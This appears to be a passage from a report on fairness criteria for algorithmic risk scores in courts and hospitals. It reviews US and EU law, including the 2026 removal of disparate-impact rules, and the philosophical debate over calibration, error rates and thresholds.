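Whether a provider's effort is reasonable depends on its size and resources, whether it used the tool as intended, whether it has a process for evaluating tools, and what the developer disclosed. HHS expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. The department declined to require any particular method of reducing bias, or to make providers tell patients which tools they use. Two hospitals might therefore both comply even if one compares rates of missed disease and the other checks calibration.

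Hospitals also depend on developers for information about a tool's inputs. HHS expected that separate disclosure requirements for certified health software would help. In October 2026 the government cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Hospitals will still have to try to identify tools, but this will be harder if developers have to disclose less.

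### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For decades, federal regulations also applied it to methods with discriminatory *effects*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) accordingly changed its regulations that December, which apply to the courts, police forces and prisons it funds. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect and without first inviting public comment.

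LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, lists three of the provisions that HHS removed:

- a ban on criteria and methods that have the effect of discriminating;
- a duty on organisations that had discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the effects;
- permission to give special consideration to race so that a programme reaches groups it serves poorly.

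Removing the permission to consider race directly affects fairness constraints. A hospital that lowers a threshold for Black patients to reach more of them can no longer cite that permission. Other race-specific remedies, such as the transplant network's waiting-time credit, may also be easier to challenge.

HHS argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that its old regulations went beyond the statute. It also argues that those regulations encouraged organisations to balance results by race to avoid investigation. Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, said it would not pressure providers to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". HHS also says in the rule that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns, causes confusion and increases costs.

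The argument about incentives has some force, because with a fixed score the simplest way to equalise results is to give each race its own threshold, which is disparate treatment. But institutions can also improve the score, for example by choosing a better target variable than cost, which does not require using race.

Critics say that a test of intent misses the harm that neutral rules can do. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, written before the HHS rule, argues that lawmakers wanted federal programmes to work for people of every race, and that racially neutral design choices can do serious harm. The National Health Law Program objected to the Justice Department's rule on similar grounds, warning that it would make discriminatory effects in healthcare harder to identify, prevent and remedy. The cost score supports this concern, since its designers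 could have produced the disparity without intending to disadvantage Black patients.

The main loss is government enforcement. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so they had to rely on federal agencies to act. LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims against federally funded organisations now effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

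### What remains in force

Title VI still prohibits intentional discrimination, and HHS will consider statistical disparities along with other evidence of intent. An audit could therefore still matter in an investigation, especially if a hospital chose a tool because of its racial effects. Federal advice on such audits is not entirely consistent. The law firm Pillsbury's analysis, *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, notes that the Attorney General recommended in July 2025 that funded organisations evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, five months before the Justice Department ended liability for that impact.

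Section 92.210 also remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in the official notice of that decision, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, and according to the notice the rest of the rule is still in effect. HHS said at the time that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the unaffected protections against sex discrimination. The July change applied only to the Title VI regulations.

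What "discrimination" now means in section 92.210 is less clear. Section 1557 borrows its enforcement methods from older civil rights laws, including Title VI. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV challenged an insurance plan that made them use mail-order pharmacies. The US Supreme Court could have used the case to decide whether Section 1557 covers disparate impact, but dismissed it without answering the question, according to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard.

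The Milbank Memorial Fund reads Section 1557 as a disparate-impact law. Others could argue that race claims should follow Title VI, whose regulations no longer cover unintended effects. Hospitals must still look for tools that use the listed inputs and try to reduce the risk of discrimination. But if discrimination means only intentional conduct, a race-blind tool with unequal results may be lawful even when a better alternative exists.

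### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Other uses are "high-risk", which means they are allowed under strict conditions. They include:

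- assessments of reoffending risk by police or prison authorities, if not based solely on profiling;
- tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case;
- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and systems that rank emergency patients by urgency;
- AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also report accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Subject to safeguards, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. This exception permits the use of race in an audit but does not authorise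 a separate threshold for each race.

The Act does not require any particular fairness measure. If a chest X-ray model misses more disease in women, its developer must consider the problem, but the Act does not say whether to equalise false negative rates or preserve calibration. Separate EU law already prohibits indirect racial discrimination in healthcare, a concept similar to disparate impact. Under that law, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage must have a legitimate aim and use proportionate means.

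EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The duties are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in criminal justice, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

### Criteria that each regime permits

| Legal rule | Requires | Permits | Leaves open |
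|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on disparate treatment | The same treatment regardless of race, with very narrow exceptions | One threshold with unequal error rates | Choosing a race-blind formula for its racial results |
| *Loomis* | Warnings and limits on the score's use | Sex as an input, for accuracy | Sex or race as an input under equal protection |
| *Ewert* | Reasonable steps to ensure accuracy for Indigenous prisoners | Unequal selection rates, if the information is accurate | Which measure of accuracy to use |
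| Section 92.210 | Reasonable efforts to identify tools and reduce discrimination | Inputs such as age, with clinical evidence | Which fairness measure to use, and unintended effects |
| HHS's Title VI regulations since July 2026 | No intentional racial discrimination | Unintended disparities | How much a disparity proves about intent |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Bias checks and representative data | Sensitive data for correcting bias, with safeguards | Which fairness measure to use |

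None of these rules requires equal error rates, the criterion behind ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. A US institution can try to narrow a gap in error rates with better data or a different target variable, but setting thresholds by race carries a serious legal risk. Disparate-impact law came closest to supporting equal selection rates, but federal agencies have largely withdrawn it for race. Calibration with a single threshold is easiest to defend in the United States and Canada, if the institution can achieve it without using race.

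## Moral arguments for and against each criterion

Calibration with a single threshold may be the easiest rule to defend in an American court, but a lawful rule can still be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. They disagree about whether people are alike when they have the same risk, as defenders of calibration hold, or when they turn out to have the same outcome, as defenders of equal error rates hold.

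Equal error rates are somewhat easier to justify in diagnosis than in bail. A patient with pneumonia already has it when the doctor reads the X-ray, and she has a fairly natural complaint if the model misses pneumonia more often in women who have it than in men who have it. A judge cannot know which defendants will go on to commit a crime, so the judge cannot use that outcome to decide which defendants to treat alike.

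### The case for calibration

The basic argument is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a risk score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. At that score, 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants detained would not have been rearrested. The judge has in effect set a lower threshold for Black defendants without any reason.

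Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that none of the usual statistical criteria except calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. He describes an algorithm that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it fails.

Suppose each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. It is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

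Now suppose that the people and coins happen to fall as follows, and that the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
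| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm fails equal selection rates, equal error rates, predictive parity and equal accuracy, and it gives people with the same outcome different average scores in the two rooms. These failures occur because Room B has more coins with nearly even odds, which nobody can predict well, and not because of base rates, which are equal in both rooms. If the algorithm is fair, fairness cannot require any of the criteria it fails.

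Hedden's example does not rule out calibration, but it could not have done so, because the algorithm reads each person's true chance from a label. Hedden therefore gives a separate argument for calibration. If a score is miscalibrated, the same score is evidence of different chances for people in different groups, and anyone who relies on it has to treat people differently because of their group.

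He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that failing the other criteria can be evidence of a problem, such as a hidden proxy for race.

### Replies to the coin argument

The rooms in Hedden's counterexample have no history, and he admits that race and sex, unlike rooms, influence what people do and which facts end up in their records. He replies that a single counterexample, even an artificial one, is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is correct if fairness requires the same things of every group in every setting, which his critics deny. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper in which she, Eleonora Viganò and others argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

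The example of the rooms leaves out inaccuracy that the designer could easily fix. Suppose the labels in room B are so worn that the designer can read them only roughly, although a little cleaning would make them clear. The scores could still be calibrated, but the people in room B would get worse predictions because nobody had cleaned their labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the designer could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their view fits the colorectal cancer data better than Hedden's does, since Black patients' family histories were less informative.

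Another reply, from the philosopher Lily Hu, is that calibration does not give scores a shared meaning even on its own terms, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but overstated women's risk relative to men's, so a Black woman could not assume that her score meant what the label suggested. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. An institution can reasonably answer that it will check the groups that matter most socially, but it then needs a moral argument for its choice of groups, which the idea of a shared meaning does not provide.

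In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, an employer might find that a good interview predicts success better for applicants from one region than from another, and few people would call the interview biased for that reason alone. But employers seldom measure such differences, and many applicants would probably object if they learned that the same interview rating consistently understated one group's ability.

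Calibration can also conflict with leaving race out. Hedden changes his example so that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated score is one based on the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration here and give up blindness to groups. Designers of medical formulas face the same choice when they know that groups differ but cannot yet measure the cause.

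### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed an alternative in 2022. *Base rate tracking* requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate of A − base rate of B

Eva argues that it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier, or to exaggerate the difference between them. The weaker form of calibration, which requires only that a score mean the same in both groups, can miss such exaggeration. The two-group table from the start has scores of 0.6 and 0.2. If every 0.6 is relabeled as 0.9, a 0.9 still corresponds to a 60% chance in both groups, so the weaker form holds. But the average scores become 0.55 and 0.375, a gap of 17.5 percentage points between groups whose base rates differ by 10 points. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies Eva's criterion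 to COMPAS, which meets the weaker form of calibration.

Base rate tracking alone permits much worse scores. Suppose the designer gives group B's 250 high scores to randomly chosen members of the group. The group's average score stays at 0.3, so the scoring still satisfies the criterion. But a score of 0.6 now means a 60% chance in group A and a 30% chance in group B, and it is useless for telling members of group B apart. This does not refute Eva, who treats the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. An auditor would still have to check something else, though.

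The intuition behind it is also open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of airport security, where all passengers have their bags scanned although some are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Many people regard that as fair *because* it ignores differences in risk.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equalised odds (equal error rates), except in trivial cases. If people with the outcome have an average score of y in both groups, and people without it have an average score of x in both groups, then the gap between the groups' average scores is (y − x) times the gap in base rates. Base rate tracking requires these two gaps to be equal. When base rates differ, that is possible only if y is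 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

### The case for equal error rates

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration is ill-suited to measuring fairness because it concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby has been sleeping. The baby almost certainly does not have rabies, but the doctor recommends the injections anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another example, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should find John liable if Bill is suing him but acquit him if he is on trial for a crime, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making one pay damages.

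Decisions therefore depend on how bad each kind of error is, and Hellman argues that the balance should be the same for every group. A court would be discriminating if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. One sign of such a double standard is a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. These figures look as if needless detention was treated as less serious when the defendant was Black.

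Hellman says this appearance is misleading because error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court with even standards would produce a very different error ratio from one that saw only strong cases. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness and says they create two duties.

A group's base rate may be high partly because police arrest its members more readily, so the data need closer checking than usual. A second concern applies even if the data are accurate. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison longer for that reason makes no factual mistake, but it uses one injustice as the ground for another harm. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*. It is a serious objection even to a score that is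 both accurate and calibrated.

The ratio may not be needed to raise the objection. A board could learn that abuse was among the inputs by reading the formula, and it could find a difference in base rates by counting. The ratio mainly shows who bears the consequences. Hellman recommends improving accuracy rather than equalizing the ratios. She would let designers use race to decide how much weight to give other facts. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. She thinks US law forbids this use of race less often than designers assume.

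### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long rejects the idea that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two discussion sections, where each paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes, so the teacher's Bs are right 80% of the time in both sections.

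Among students who deserved an A, 2 of 20 (10%) in section 1 and 4 of 10 (40%) in section 2 wrongly got a B. Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not that his section was treated unfairly, because the same teacher applied the same standard to every paper and Filbert's grade would have been no better if his paper had been in section 1's pile.

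To equalise the rates, the teacher would have to mark the sections by different standards. Similarly, courts that equalised false positive rates would generally have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same risk. Long allows different thresholds for different groups, but only if an error harms one group more. He thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. That argument would hold even if the base rates were identical.

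The grading example shows that unequal rates can arise without any double standard. It is less convincing about what the people in jail are owed. Being in section 2 did not cause students to write weaker papers, and the teacher did not assign students to the sections. In a US court, the state has influenced both the defendants' circumstances and their arrest records. An innocent Black defendant can accept that the judge would have treated a white defendant with the same score identically and still object that innocent people in his community go to jail twice as often. His complaint is about how a public burden is distributed, and Long's argument, which concerns procedure, does not refute it.

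One argument against equalising false positive rates as the remedy is that a court can close the gap between Black and white defendants by detaining more harmless white defendants, which would help no Black defendant.

### Equal selection and equal access

Fewer people defend equal selection rates, because even a perfect predictor would violate this criterion when base rates differ. Suppose a clinic knows exactly which patients will fall ill, 400 of 1,000 in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. To treat 350 from each group, it would have to turn away 50 people in the first group who will fall ill and treat 50 in the second who will not.

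The better arguments for equal shares start from why base rates differ. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, considers a risk score that makes no mistakes. It would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, but it would also send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because discrimination in schooling, housing and employment has left Black communities with more of the conditions that lead to crime. Green regards that as punishing people for the effects of injustice. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, likewise argues that equal accuracy does not secure equal justice, and turns to relational equality, which concerns whether people stand as equals in society.

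This is a strong argument against treating accuracy as sufficient, but it does not directly justify equal detention rates. A court that released higher-risk defendants to equalise those rates would not change the schools or housing.

In medicine, need is usually a better argument for equal access than for equal selection rates. People who are equally ill should have the same chance of care, whichever group they belong to, so a sicker group should get more places. The cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited already selected a larger share of Black patients than of white patients, so equal selection rates would have taken places from the sicker group. Equal selection rates are more defensible as a fallback when a hospital has good reason to think its records of need are too poor to use.

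Past injustice can also justify a remedy without justifying equal shares. For example, the US transplant network restored lost waiting time to Black candidates based on each person's loss, without aiming for a particular transplant rate.

The patient who most needs treatment may not be the one who would gain most from it. Suppose two patients need the same liver. The first will die within a month without it and would live five years with it, while the second would live three years without it and fifteen with it. The first has the greater need, but the second would gain twelve years rather than about five. Passing over the first patient is a false negative if the hospital aims to help the neediest, but the correct decision if it aims to add the most years of life. A hospital cannot compare false negative rates between groups until it has chosen its aim.

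Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that transplant algorithms have favoured maximising benefit over other values, such as what patients deserve, apparently without much public debate. He also cites a study that found that giving scarce Covid-19 vaccines to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest. Such a policy would reward people for mixing more and would neglect society's duty to protect the frail. Comparing error rates could not show which of these considerations should take priority.

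### What courts and hospitals are trying to do

Each criterion is easier to defend for some aims than for others:

| Aim | What the institution tries to do | Criterion that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Detain the people most likely to do serious harm | Calibration for that harm, with one threshold |
| Liberty | Jail as few harmless people as possible | Low false positive rates, whether or not they are equal |
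| Desert | Respond to what people have done and how far they are to blame | Limits on which facts the score uses |
| Medical need | Give equally ill people the same chance of care | Calibration for illness, or equal false negative rates |
| Medical benefit | Treat the people who would gain most | Calibration for the gain from treatment |

Courts have to combine the first three, and the weight they give to liberty determines the threshold. If only the two kinds of error matter, a court should detain a person when the risk exceeds

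harm of a needless detention / (harm of a needless detention + harm of a missed crime)

Under a simple form of a rule that Long sets out, the threshold for detention depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed crime. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to detention, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. In the lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites, a missed crime is 2.6 times as bad as a needless detention, which gives a threshold of 1/3.6, or 28%. Among men in the highest category of PATTERN's violence scale, between 32% and 43% had a new violent arrest within three years, depending on race. A court that used such a category would detain all of these men under the second threshold and release nearly all of them under Blackstone's. The choice of weights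 can therefore affect far more people than the choice between calibration and equal error rates.

Narayanan describes an attempt by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson to find the weights. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and the researchers concluded that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them. The answers could change if the question were asked differently. Long raises the deeper worry that jailing a harmless person may violate a right, and it is unclear whether anyone may trade rights against harms as the formula does.

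The principle that people should be punished only as they deserve is hard to reconcile with prediction of any kind. A defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted, and nobody deserves jail for a crime that other people with similar records tend to commit. At sentencing, youth raises a person's risk of reoffending but lowers their blame. Virginia's judges resisted a score that added points for youth for this reason, and changing the score's error rates would not have met their objection.

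Scholars also disagree about whose interests to count. Hellman compares only the people who receive scores. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose view she discusses, would ask whether a tool does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including crime victims and defendants' families. Much violence is between members of the same racial group, so a policy that detains more Black defendants could protect some Black residents while harming others. Huq's question seems the better one for a legislature deciding whether to use a score, but a net benefit to other people of his race would be little comfort to a harmless defendant who was detained.

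### Courts that help and treatments that harm

A common rule of thumb is that courts should equalise false positive rates across groups and clinics should equalise false negative rates. This assumes that courts use high-risk flags to punish people and clinics use them to help.

Courts can also use risk scores to help defendants. Long imagines a cash payment to everyone whom COMPAS rates as likely to be rearrested. A false positive then gives money to someone who would have stayed out of trouble, while a false negative is the worse mistake because it misses someone who needed help. By that standard, white defendants in Broward County were at a disadvantage, since COMPAS had a higher false negative rate for them. Requiring equal false positive rates is meant to protect Black defendants from jail, but here it would force the court to set a higher threshold for them, so fewer would be paid. The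 same reasoning applies to real services such as drug treatment, housing or rides to court, provided that they are voluntary. If a defendant goes to jail for missing a treatment session, a false positive becomes dangerous again.

Medical treatment can also do harm. Some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, while surgery to remove them can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Suppose the two-group table describes a model used to choose men for surgery by predicting which cancers would become dangerous. It selects 200 of the 600 men in group A without such a cancer, and 100 of the 700 in group B. If one operation in ten causes lasting damage, unnecessary surgery causes it in 20 men in group A and 10 in group B. Group A could object to this for the same reason it could object to detention.

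But the model also misses 100 dangerous cancers in group A and 150 in group B, so group B has a complaint too. Which complaint is more serious depends on how many of those cancers surgery would have cured. In the rabies case, failing to treat is clearly the worse error, because the injections do little harm and the disease kills. For most treatments, doctors need evidence about the harm from both errors, which may differ between groups if one has more complications or gets worse follow-up care.

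The institution's name is therefore a poor guide to the right criterion.

### Changing the decision instead of the score

Green thinks the search for the right criterion should start earlier, with the conditions that make the conflict between criteria a problem. In court, the conflict is a problem because an oppressed group has a higher base rate and the court also punishes people for being high risk. Reformers can change either of these conditions.

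Governments can reduce the difference in risk between groups before a decision is made. Green cites evidence that access to education, welfare and affordable housing lowers crime, and he would also decriminalise some conduct. After the decision, governments can reduce the harm that follows a high score by detaining fewer people, responding to risk with support instead of jail, and limiting the damage that detention does to a person's job prospects and legal case. Algorithms may help, for example by finding people whose criminal records qualify for deletion. If a decision involves neither an unjust difference between groups nor a harmful consequence, Green accepts the ordinary fairness criteria as a suitable test.

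The theorems still apply after these reforms, unless the base rates become equal. Suppose a county detained everyone whom COMPAS flagged, and then replaced jail with voluntary help for a randomly chosen half of them. Among people with no new arrest, the share in jail would fall from 44.8% to 22.4% for Black defendants and from 23.5% to about 11.7% for white defendants. The ratio between the groups would stay at 1.9, but half as many of these people would be in jail. Green argues convincingly that this reduction matters more than the ratio.

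Some of the evidence his proposals depend on is missing. He reports that reoffending did not rise in several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, but a before-and-after comparison can miss an effect that another change has hidden. Better schools and housing would take years to affect the risk of anyone now awaiting trial.

### Wrongs done to everyone scored

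Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, raises a different objection, that comparing groups cannot reveal a wrong the state does to every defendant equally. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, the state would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score they could hardly understand or challenge.

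He gives examples from outside courts and hospitals. A company that sold software for rating job applicants' video interviews could have passed a bias audit, yet journalists found that adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score considerably. In the Netherlands, the government used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often using flawed data and with no chance to appeal. Those people needed an explanation and a hearing more than equal error rates. The scandal brought down the cabinet.

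Focusing on scores can also lead people to overlook cheaper ways to help. Suppose a clinic has 160 places, and 60% of them, or 96, go to patients who need one. A better model would raise the share to 65%, or 104 patients. If the same money instead paid for 20 more places, and only half of those went to patients in need, the clinic would reach 106. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that expanding a programme can, under some conditions, do more good than improving its predictions.

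Group comparisons are still useful. Nobody could have found the bias in the cost score by examining one patient's treatment, because each decision looked reasonable on its own. Narayanan regards unequal error rates as a warning sign, but he does not think a rule should require them to be equal. He thinks the public should decide through politics how much disparity to accept, because a criterion that most people reject will not last, however well philosophers defend it.

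### The thresholds that remain

A judge cannot wait for better housing policy before deciding today's cases, and a clinic with 160 places has to leave some patients out. Removing the score would not solve this problem, because the judge would still have to estimate each defendant's risk. As Long argues, anyone who makes such decisions sets a threshold, whether or not they write it down, and that threshold reflects how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

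Green and Narayanan add that the height of the threshold is open to argument, and that this question comes before any comparison of groups. In the earlier example of groups C and D, detaining everyone with a 40% risk gave false positive rates of 40% and 20%. If the court raised its threshold above 40%, it would release all 750 detainees and eliminate the gap without separate thresholds. It would spare 450 people a needless detention, but the other 300 would commit crimes. If support services prevented a third of those crimes, 200 would remain. The county would still have to decide whether sparing 450 people jail was worth 200 crimes, and it could not decide that by checking calibration or comparing error rates.
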